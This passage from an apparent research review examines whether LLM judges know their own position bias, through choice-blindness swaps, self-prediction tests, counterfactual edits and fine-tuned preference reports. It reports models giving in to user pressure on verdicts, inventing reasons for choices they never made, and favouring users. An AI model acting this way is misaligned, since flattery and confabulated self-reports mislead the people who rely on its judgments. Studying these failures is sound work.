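To see how much the models relied on their earlier reasoning, Wu ran another version in which the first reply contained only a label. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The paper's abstract presents this increase as the general finding, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Six almost always corrected the user with or without their earlier reasoning, and acceptance fell in one model.

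Wu concludes that some models match the user's claim superficially against their own earlier text, while others go back to the original responses. The experiment doesn't establish that any model goes back to the responses, because the label was still there and a model could have read only that. A long explanation in favour of B may be harder to overlook than a single letter.

Accepting the mistake isn't clear evidence of blindness either. A model may have argued for Response A because the user asked it to, much as some of Grassi's participants did. Asking the model afterwards which response it originally chose would help to show whether it missed the swap or noticed it and went along with the request.

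Wu also reports that models accepted the wrong choice more often when their first preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the dataset's human label and weak if it didn't. This measures agreement with people, not how close the decision was for the model.

In a third version, the user correctly named the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. A coding error had spoiled this version for the other two. A model that gives in here is changing its verdict under pressure rather than losing track of its choice, which the user has just stated. Giving in is a fault in a judge, but it doesn't show whether the model knows what it chose.

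| What the experimenter does | Choice in the transcript | What a model needs in order to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Calmly names the wrong choice | The real one | To read the transcript and correct the user |
| Names the real choice and urges the other | The real one | To keep its verdict under pressure |
| Replaces the choice in the transcript | The false one | Some sign, apart from the record, that the choice was not its own |

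Only the last of these resembles a swapped photograph.

### When the record itself is false

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment of this kind. A model had to say which of two numbers was even, a task easy enough for it to get right every time. The experimenters then replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong number and asked for a final answer. The model changed the answer shown in the transcript in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the transcript showed its real answer.

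This shows that the model did not simply copy what the transcript attributed to it. But it didn't need to remember its first answer, because it could check again which number was even. In some of these trials, the model also received advice, supposedly from another model, so the cases where it kept the false answer don't show that it mistook that answer for its own.

Solving the problem again would be a much less reliable way to detect a swap when the two texts are closely matched. A judge with a strong position bias might choose the first text again, notice that the transcript lists "second" as its choice, and suspect an edit. It would then have detected the swap because of its bias, though it might be unable to report that bias.

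Researchers have also asked models directly whether text in their own turns is genuine. One question in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a warning that someone may have tampered with the model's earlier messages, while another only asks whether the model wrote every word. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained further after the initial text prediction recognise and react to their own output. One of its prompts tells the model to look for an abrupt change of style or an opening that sounds like someone else. An outside observer who knew the model's style could use the same clues, though a planted choice of a single label would contain far fewer of them.

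### Secret choices that a model never made

A model can also describe an earlier choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open-weight models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov wrote that reply into the transcript and later had the models say which option they had chosen.

A language model computes its next word from the text so far. Every run of the game had the same text up to the question, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have been holding option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. Yet its answers were spread over the ten options. Each answer sounded like a memory, but the model chose an option only when it answered the question.

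Shkolnikov compared this with games in which the prompt said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the value listed beside the option, they were right in all 160 cases. The models could therefore retain a secret choice if the text contained one.

The models also gave reasons for whichever choice appeared in the transcript. If the prompt supplied a reason too, such as that the option was an even number, they repeated that reason. A stated reason can therefore be read correctly from the transcript or invented to fit the choice, and the wording alone may not show which.

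The experiment gives strong reason not to treat an answer about a past choice as proof that the choice existed. It doesn't show that judge models make up their verdicts in the same way. A judge normally writes its verdict down, and the texts it compares may have led it to favour one before it wrote anything. But a rationale written after the verdict has the same weakness as the explanations in the game, because the model produces its reasons from text that already includes the verdict.

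### Whose answer the model thinks it is defending

In their main experiment, Kumaran and colleagues tested how much a model is influenced by an answer that appears to be its own. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it choose again, sometimes with advice credited to another model. The transcript showed its first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others.

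The model changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the same first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The answer was Gemma's in both experiments, so the effect depended on whom the prompt named as its source. Any independent ability Gemma may have had to recognise its own answer did not override the false credit here.

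GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them. All of these models are now old, and they were answering questions about city latitudes rather than comparing texts. If the effect extends to judges, a judge that has just written "the first summary is better" might become more confident in that verdict and therefore less likely to say that order decided it. An experimenter could test this by showing some judges their own verdict, and others the same verdict credited to another judge, before asking whether order had mattered.

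### A version for order bias

Choice blindness experiments test whether someone knows what they chose, not why they chose it. A judge model could correct every false statement about its verdicts and still be unable to report that it picked the second text because of its position. Similarly, a shopper might notice at once if someone swapped her stockings for another pair, yet deny that position on the table had influenced her choice.

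The reasons people and models give can tell us more if the experiment separates the possible influences. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach with 80 people who chose faces by moving a mouse cursor. People accepted the wrong face in 77% of trials when it appeared in the place they had selected. In other trials, the computer forced the cursor to the opposite side but showed people the face they had wanted, and they rejected it 59% of the time. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly by how the selection went, although they may have been reacting to the forced movement rather than to the face's position.

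With a judge model, the experimenter can vary the order of the texts and the recorded choice independently. A proposed design, which has no results yet, starts with pairs on which the judge nearly always chooses the first text, whichever text that is. To find such pairs, the experimenter needs to run the judge repeatedly in both orders. Otherwise, a choice planted in the record might be one the judge would sometimes make by chance.

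Suppose a judge compares an essay on rivers with an essay on lakes and chooses whichever comes first. The experimenter takes the transcript with rivers first, replaces the verdict with "lakes", the choice the judge made in the reversed order, and asks the judge to explain why it chose lakes. The experimenter does the same with the other order and also keeps an unaltered transcript for each order, which gives four versions.

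The judge's reasons could depend on the recorded choice, the content of the essays, or their position. To predict which essay the reasons would support if they depended on content, the experimenter first asks the judge to grade each essay alone, so that order can't influence the grades. Suppose the rivers essay gets the higher grade. The last three columns show which essay the reasons would support in each case.

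| First essay | Choice on record | If reasons follow the record | If they follow content | If they follow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Rivers (real) | Rivers | Rivers | Rivers |
| Rivers | Lakes (planted) | Lakes | Rivers | Rivers |
| Lakes | Lakes (real) | Lakes | Rivers | Lakes |
| Lakes | Rivers (planted) | Rivers | Rivers | Lakes |

All three explanations predict the same reasons in the first row, so one ordinary rationale does little to help us choose between them. Their predictions differ in the other rows. Raters who don't know the order or the recorded choice would decide which essay each set of reasons supports, as Johansson's raters did with faces. Praise for "clarity" would count as too vague, but praise for an accurate account of river deltas would not.

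The record and position may also both influence the reasons. Suppose the reasons support rivers in 95%, 15%, 5% and 75% of runs in the four rows, from top to bottom. The average is 85% when the recorded choice is rivers and 10% when it is lakes, so the record shifts the reasons by 75 percentage points. The average is 55% when rivers comes first and 40% when lakes does, so position shifts them by 15 points.

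Shkolnikov's results suggest that the record would have the largest effect, especially if the prompt asks the judge to defend its choice. A neutral request to compare the essays would make the effects of content and position easier to see. The transcript should contain only the verdict, because the judge's earlier reasoning would give it an explanation to repeat. For some pairs, the transcript should attribute the verdict to another judge, to test whether the model explains its own supposed choice differently from someone else's.

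The judge could praise whichever essay came first without knowing why, so even a large effect of position on its reasons would not show self-knowledge. After the judge explains the choice, the experimenter would therefore ask whether the recorded choice was its own and whether the order of the essays had led to it. A judge with some access to its bias should object to planted choices more often than to real ones, and should blame order more often for the real ones.

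An outside observer who knew that this judge favours the first text could produce the same pattern by calling a recorded choice of the second text suspicious and saying that order explained a choice of the first. The judge's answers would therefore have to be more accurate than the observer's.

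## Predicting one's own answer to a changed prompt, and correcting for bias

An experimenter can also ask a judge model which of two essays it would have chosen if they had come in the other order, then swap the essays, run the model in a new conversation and compare its choice with the prediction. This is a stronger test than asking "Did the order affect you?", because no single run can settle that question. It is also harder to evade, since it asks the model to name one essay, which the swapped run can check, rather than answer that order "may have played a role".

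As with other self-reports, the scoring has to allow for stock answers and for chance.

To allow for chance, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, counted an edit as changing a model's behaviour only if the rate of that behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points. They counted it as making no difference if the rate moved by at most 15 points, and left out everything in between. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. After they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did. The right answer to "Would renaming them change your description?" is therefore yes. A study of order bias could choose its pairs of prompts in the same way.

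Models may underestimate how often their answers would change. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models that accept two kinds of input, such as pictures and text, answered with one withheld and predicted the answer they would give with both. Across several wordings of the request, their answers changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons. Removing the request's reminder that repeating the current answer was normal raised the median predicted rate of change on one task from 10.3% to 32.0%. Predicting the effect of a missing picture is harder in one way than predicting the effect of swapping two texts, because a judge has already read both texts.

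### The smallest edit that would change the answer

Some experimenters let the model choose the change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million. Each model answered for all 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers knew where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a house so that the model would give the opposite answer.

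When models were free to make any edit, they nearly always succeeded. In a similar task about people's incomes, 97% of the edits worked. But the edits were often far larger than necessary. To push a house's value above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%, because most edits were now too small. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest working edit 2.9% of the time when they were free to make any edit and 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest.

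Suppose a model classifies a 3,000-square-foot house as cheap and would change its answer at 4,200. Editing the size to 10,000 square feet would change the answer, but anyone who knows that big houses cost more could suggest that edit. Editing it to 3,500 would be a smaller edit but wouldn't change the answer. To make a small edit that does change the answer, the model needs a roughly accurate estimate of its own threshold.

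Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The thresholds were stable, since 91.4% of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The stronger models could also compare the sizes of edits almost perfectly. But in 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer, and it wrote as if the threshold belonged to another system.

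They then gave this model a six-step plan to propose an edit, predict its own response and adjust the edit accordingly. The share of working edits on the house task rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the edits became slightly larger. The model now predicted its own responses, but was often wrong. This was one model on one task, but its poor results were evidently not due only to a failure to make predictions.

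*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) had ten Llama and Qwen models edit film reviews to change their own verdict on whether the review was positive, or edit a passage to change their verdict on whether a statement followed from it. Larger models succeeded much more often. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits worked 4% of the time and the largest one's 89%. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

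The tasks probably explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Both asked for minimal edits and included a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The version in the 2026 study changed its own verdict on 82% to 96% of film reviews, depending on the prompt, while the version in the 2025 study did so for only 15% of houses. A small change of wording can greatly change what a review means. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" will change most readers' verdict along with the model's, but a small change to a house's floor area has no comparable effect.

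The measures differ too. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, which doesn't show how close an edit came to the smallest one that would have worked. A review could change from hostile to glowing and still count as lightly edited. Their results show that larger models are better at finding and changing the words that decide a verdict, but an outside observer could often find the same words.

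Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking models to list the decisive words before editing. This usually brought the edits closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as important. But the edits worked more often than with the plain prompt in 11 of 20 settings and less often in the other nine. So an explanation can look more reasonable to people without reflecting the model's behavior more accurately.

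In tests of order bias, the experimenter chooses the change, so a model cannot make its prediction safe by proposing a more drastic one. An experimenter could still use the idea of a smallest edit by asking a model judging two essays how many factual errors the first would need before the model chose the second. If the model favours the first slot and can report that bias accurately, it should give a higher number for an essay in the first slot than for the same essay in the second.

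### Imagining not knowing

A model can also try to predict the decision it would make without some piece of information. Brian Christian and Matan Mazor tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions from an earlier dataset, such as whether to approve a person's loan, and varied the person's race and gender in each. A "blinded" version of each decision left out both race and gender.

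This design measures bias in a single decision. Christian and Mazor converted the model's probability p of answering yes to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The bias is the difference between the log odds with the personal details and without them. If the probability of a yes is 0.79 with an applicant's details and 0.50 without them, the difference is about 1.3. Nobody can measure a person's bias this way, because a person who has read the details can't go back to not knowing them.

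The researchers then asked the models what they would have decided if they had not known the person's race or gender. If a model could predict itself perfectly, there would be zero difference between this answer and the one it gives when the prompt leaves out race and gender.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from blinded answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from blinded answer |
|---|---|---|
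| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a copy of the text without the details | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models' answers were furthest from their blinded answers when they were asked to imagine not knowing the person's demographics. Differences between demographic groups shrank somewhat under the first three instructions, so the models treated people more evenly even though they predicted their own blinded answers less accurately. Sometimes they overcorrected. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 by default but disfavoured them by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

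Log odds can make these errors look larger than they are. A move from 99% to 99.99% is a change of 4.6 in log odds, although the model would answer yes either way. The extra instruction may also have shifted the answers for reasons unrelated to self-prediction. Even so, asking a model what it would have done without a biasing fact was a poor substitute for removing the fact.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models hardly used it by default or when told not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, or to say what they would have decided without knowing them, they used it in 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but 18% to 33% of its requests still revealed gender through pronouns, as did more than half of Qwen's.

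The researchers wrote a correctly blinded request into the conversation and supplied the copy's reply, to see what the models would do with a good answer. Both models mostly followed the reply. Their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than under any instruction alone, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

In a second experiment, the models had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else, and the copy did not know which party was the user. Qwen followed the copy's verdict 94% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 89% when it did not. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 83% and 76%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes sided with the user knowingly. The models could see the unbiased verdict, but a bias towards the user could have outweighed it without the models recognising that bias.

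Christian and Mazor averaged over the order of the two parties' accounts and left primacy effects for future work. To check for an order effect, a model acting as judge could send a copy of itself the two texts in reverse order, or send each text alone for a grade. If the copy reached a different verdict on the reversed texts, the judge could report that the result depended on order. That report would be useful, but any observer could draw the same conclusion from the copy's reply, so it would not be evidence of privileged access.

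### Warnings and second looks

An easier remedy is to warn the judge. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had three judges compare 500 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. In one condition, the prompt warned about position bias. In another, the judge first gave a verdict, then examined it for bias and decided again.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, standard prompt | After a warning | After reviewing its verdict |
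|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

Each method helped two judges and made the third slightly less consistent. With 500 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly two to four points, and Yin and colleagues report no significance tests, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Self-review improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven biases and three judges, all except position bias in gpt-oss-120b.

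Even a clear improvement after a warning would not show that the judge had known about its bias. The warning described position bias as a tendency to favour "whichever output appears first" and told the judge to reconsider if it noticed itself doing this. A judge could follow this advice by always holding the first answer to a slightly higher standard. If it had been favouring the first answer by the same amount, this would remove its bias and look like self-knowledge. But the same adjustment would make an unbiased judge favour the second answer, and it would increase the bias of a judge that already favoured the second.

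A warning might also just make the judge read more carefully, so that its verdict depends more on quality and less on position. A judge that stays biased after a warning may be able to identify its bias but not correct it. Wilson and colleagues found that people could not easily avoid the effect of a number even when they had been warned about it.

A better experiment would warn judges about position bias without saying which slot they favour, and would include judges that favour the first slot, judges that favour the second, and judges with no bias. If each biased judge shifted away from its favoured slot and the unbiased judges did not shift, that would suggest the judges had some information about their own bias. An outside observer who knew each judge's record could make the same corrections, so the experimenter would also need to check whether each judge changed the particular verdicts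 that depended on order.

Two of Yin and colleagues' controls count against the impression that self-review is closer to introspection. In the first, they told Claude either that it was reviewing its own verdict or that the verdict came from a different model. Its final verdicts agreed across orders 91.2% and 92.0% of the time, respectively, so it did not matter whose verdict Claude thought it was reviewing. In the second, the review prompt asked about "any systematic bias" without mentioning position, and the final verdicts agreed 93.2% of the time. Claude may simply benefit from reconsidering a verdict. Asking it to reconsider without mentioning bias at all would help to settle this.

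Each review also ended with a "yes" or "no" on whether the verdict was biased, but nobody appears to have scored these self-reports. Because the researchers had run every pair in both orders, they could have checked whether "yes" was more common when the verdict flipped. Their examples of another bias give some reason to doubt that the self-reports were accurate. When judges chose a false answer because it cited an invented or discredited source, the review typically noted the problem but still called the verdict unbiased, on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

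In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduces anchoring. Seven models averaged 0.163 on a scale from 0 (no anchoring) to 1 (maximum anchoring). Restating the numbers lowered anchoring by 0.015, about a tenth of that average. The score fell on all five questions and in five of the seven models, but with so few questions the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring.

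A model can restate a number without knowing whether the number affected it, so this small improvement would not be evidence of self-knowledge even if further tests confirmed it. The method also has no obvious equivalent for order bias, because order gives a judge no separate number to restate.

### Running both orders

An experimenter who can ask a judge what it would say in the other order can usually just run the judge in that order. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about their own prediction task, which they value as a test rather than a practical tool. Running both orders requires no self-knowledge from the judge, but the experimenter must decide how to combine the two verdicts.

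The simplest rule accepts a winner only if the judge chooses the same text in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses this rule and lists the remaining pairs separately, because a reversal marks a comparison that the judge cannot resolve. The list shows users which verdicts changed with the order, which is much of what they would want from a self-report. But the rule can leave few verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran 1,120 pairs in both orders, and the verdicts conflicted in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

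Verdicts that stay the same when the two texts are swapped can still be informative. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries where a judge's choices stayed the same after the swap for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a contradiction, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But in the worst settings, the choices stayed the same for all three pairs in only 117 to 161 of 800 sets. Two matching verdicts are also weak evidence of a preference in any one pair, since a judge choosing at random would pick the same text twice half the time.

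Letting the judge declare a tie reduces the conflicts. When judges compared the summaries one criterion at a time, Zarei and colleagues found that combining an "equal" option with a reflection step cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. But a judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent and never pick a winner, so they also report how often each judge chose the same winner in both orders.

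Another approach is to average the results from the two answer orders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) does this with models that return a probability for each answer but no explanation. All of these models had a position bias. Each answer appears once in each slot, so the average favours neither slot, but it may still hide most of the judge's preference.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, explain why with a simple model. Each text gets a score with some random variation, and the text in the favoured slot gets a bonus β. If text B is better on average by δ, the chance that the judge chooses B is Φ((δ + β)/√2) when B is in the favoured slot and Φ((δ − β)/√2) when it is not, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 0.5, this gives:

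| Bonus for the favoured slot (β) | B wins in the favoured slot | B wins in the other slot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 1 | 86% | 36% | 61% |
| 3 | 99% | 4% | 52% |

The judge's underlying preference for B is the same in every row, but position bias makes it hard to detect in the last one. An experimenter would need about 24 runs in each order to distinguish the average from an even split by two standard errors without position bias, and about 170 with the largest bonus. If the judge gives the same answer on every run of a given order, repetition does not help, and B wins in one order and loses in the other.

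Graded verdicts can preserve more of a judge's preference. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), judges rate the first text from +2 (much better than the second) to −2 (much worse). Suppose a judge prefers text A to text B by q and favours the first slot by b. Its rating is q + b when A comes first and −q + b when B does, so half the difference between the ratings is q and half their sum is b. If the ratings are +2 and 0, for example, the judge's preference for A and its bias towards the first slot are each one step.

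This calculation fails near the ends of the scale. If the preference q is 2 and the slot bias b is 1, the first rating should be 3, but the judge can only give 2. The second rating is −1, so the formula gives a preference of 1.5 and a slot bias of 0.5, both of which are too small. The calculation also assumes that the slot bias is the same in both orders and adds to the preference.

Using both orders doesn't correct biases toward features of the text itself, such as its length. A judge that always prefers the longer text will choose it in either order, so its biased verdict will pass the swap test. Before Zarei and colleagues made the summaries equally long, the longer one won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

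## Training models to report influences, and comparing them with outside observers

When a judge model reports a bias towards the first text and a swap test confirms it, the model may only be repeating what people have published about similar models. Researchers can control for this in two ways. They can train a model to have an arbitrary preference that neither common sense nor published research would suggest, then ask the model to describe it. They can also give an outside observer the same evidence about the model and see whether the observer describes the model equally well. So far, researchers have mostly applied these controls to attribute weights, planted hints and short answers, so the results apply only partly to order bias.

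### Teaching a model arbitrary preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the finished models further on chosen examples. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

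An option's score was the sum of its attribute values, each multiplied by that attribute's weight, and the character chose the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and the condos are equal in every other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, a condo with 0.9 for light and 0.5 for ceiling height scores 72 − 20 = 52. One with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first condo. The models were given 50 choices like this for each character, 5,000 in all, but were never given the weights.

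After this training, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and Plunkett and colleagues calculated the weights that best explained them. These fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had mostly worked. The models then reported, in separate conversations and without choosing between the options, how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so they couldn't work out their preferences by looking at their choices.

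| What the models reported | GPT-4o: correlation with fitted weights | GPT-4o-mini: correlation with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, reported by the original model without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
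| Native weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had the same common sense as the fine-tuned ones, but their reports were almost unrelated to the instilled weights. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something about their new preferences from examples that never described those preferences.

To train the models to report their weights, the researchers gave them the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. They used the intended weights as the correct answers, not the fitted ones. The models' deviations from the intended weights probably reflected common sense, and the researchers did not want the models to improve just by learning to report those deviations.

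The native weights are the most relevant to order bias, because nobody deliberately trains models to have the position biases that trouble users of judge models. To measure native weights, Plunkett and colleagues used 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. After training on accurate reports about the old characters, GPT-4o's reports about the new characters explained 50% of the variation in the fitted weights, up from 21%. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 16% to 49%.

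This result could reflect guessing, which the random weights in the earlier experiments guarded against. Another model could also guess what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal, and the training may have taught the models to turn such guesses into more accurate estimates of the weights. To check, a researcher could train a different model on the same reports and ask it to estimate GPT-4o's native weights.

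Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. They point out that training a model on Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to describe those preferences correctly without examining how it decides. They also tested only how models weigh attributes, so it is unknown whether the training would help models report other kinds of influence.

### The same test with position

Plunkett and colleagues did not instil a preference for position, but an experimenter could do so by adding one term to their rule. The character would choose the first-listed option whenever

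(score of first option) − (score of second option) + β > 0

where β is a bonus for being listed first. The experimenter would draw β at random for each character, making it positive for some, negative for others and zero for the rest.

Suppose β is 30 and the first condo scores 20 points less than the second. The first condo still wins, because −20 + 30 = 10. After a swap, the better condo comes first and wins by 50. The choice flips exactly when the two scores differ by less than 30. The experimenter would know in advance which pairs should flip, but would still have to run a swap test to confirm what the model had learned.

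The options should carry arbitrary codes in changing orders, as in Satla and Nagaraj's experiment. The model should report weights for the five attributes, for "being listed first", and for some decoys. The decoys should be factors that had no effect, like Maier's useless hint; one example is the length of an option's name. The original model should answer the same questions. It might report that language models tend to favour first options, but this would not help it report a bonus whose direction varies at random from one character to the next.

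The experimenter could then train the model to report β accurately for half of the characters and test it on the rest. The most useful test would be to have the model judge real essays or summaries and describe the position bias it already had on those tasks. If training made these descriptions more accurate, that improvement would correspond to the rise from 0.46 to 0.71.

The attribute results do not show that training would work for position bias. "Ceiling height" is a phrase in the prompt, and a model can learn to connect a weight with it. Prompts usually don't name an option's position, so the model would have to connect its behaviour with a concept that the training examples never name.

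### Outsiders who learn from the same record

Several research papers compare a language model with outside observers, a control that Nisbett and Wilson used with people. A forum post in August 2026 complained that experiments on introspection in language models had left this control out, but its author had looked at 22 posts about language models on one site, none of which used it.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict small facts about their own answers. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the second character of its answer is "u". The model had to name that character without writing any reasoning first. Asking for a character instead of the whole answer matters because a model could produce the whole answer by ignoring the question and continuing the text.

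The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then tested how well both models predicted Llama's behaviour on kinds of text that were not in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with the roles swapped. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be explained by one model being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

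The ability came from training. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Even after training, the weaker GPT-3.5 beat outside observers by only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, by internally working out what they would write and then reading off the requested character. This would be useful for order bias, because a judge could simulate its verdict on the swapped texts. But the models failed when the answer was long, such as when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also could not detect when an opinion had biased their answers. That failure is more relevant to order bias than their success at predicting single characters of text, because it concerns an influence on the answer.

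Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained a better result for a planted influence in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. After equivalent training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right far more often than Llama 3.1 8B did. Before training, Qwen3-8B got both right only 8.9% of the time, mainly because it rarely predicted any change.

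Karvonen and colleagues repeated this comparison between Qwen and Llama with more varied edits to prompts, including the renamed parameters described earlier. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself or about the other model, then tested it on well over a thousand new cases. Each model did as well on cases about the other model as that model did on cases about itself.

| Study | What the trained models predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
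|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Facts about Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Facts about GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B's answer without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of varied edits on Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B | No advantage | About equal |

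The training in this last study made the models' reports more accurate. In one test, a user stated an opinion, and Qwen3-8B had to predict whether its own answer would change if the opinion were removed. Before training, it answered yes essentially every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion changed its answer and 9% of those where it did not. A much larger Qwen model always answered no before training, and afterwards it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where removing the opinion changed its answer.

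However, the accuracy gained through training apparently did not depend on private information. On the varied edits, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training for the task and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from the one with hints. The advantage may be fragile. It may also take more data to appear on a varied task, because a model has to learn how it generally behaves before it can benefit from any private signal, and learning this takes less data when there is only one type of hint.

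Another possible explanation is the length of the answers. In the hint experiment, the model had to predict a single letter, which it might be able to simulate. Karvonen's group mostly asked about features of long responses, which Binder and colleagues found that models struggled to predict. If this explanation is right, order bias should be relatively easy to report, since a verdict can be as short as "first" or "second". Reporting it would be harder if the judge reasons at length before giving a verdict.

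### How closely the outsider resembles the model

A model can also predict its own behaviour better than an outside model can because the two models differ, even if neither has special access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. Its answers about itself should therefore match its own behaviour best, just as they should match a similar model's behaviour better than a dissimilar one's. To show privileged access, a model would have to do better than this similarity predicts.

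Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" They checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of other models, including models that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training.

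Song and colleagues found that a model's answers had a correlation of at most 0.25 with its own probabilities. Once they accounted for similarity between models, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than another model's answers did. They found the same when models chose the better next word in a passage, whether the passage came from Wikipedia or was a random string of words.

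This is weaker evidence about reports of bias than it may appear. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, so a model could answer it from its knowledge of grammar, even if it could have reported its own probabilities when asked for them. The models also had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models did poorly without it. But the warning about similarity applies to any comparison with outsiders. For example, when Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, the older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself.

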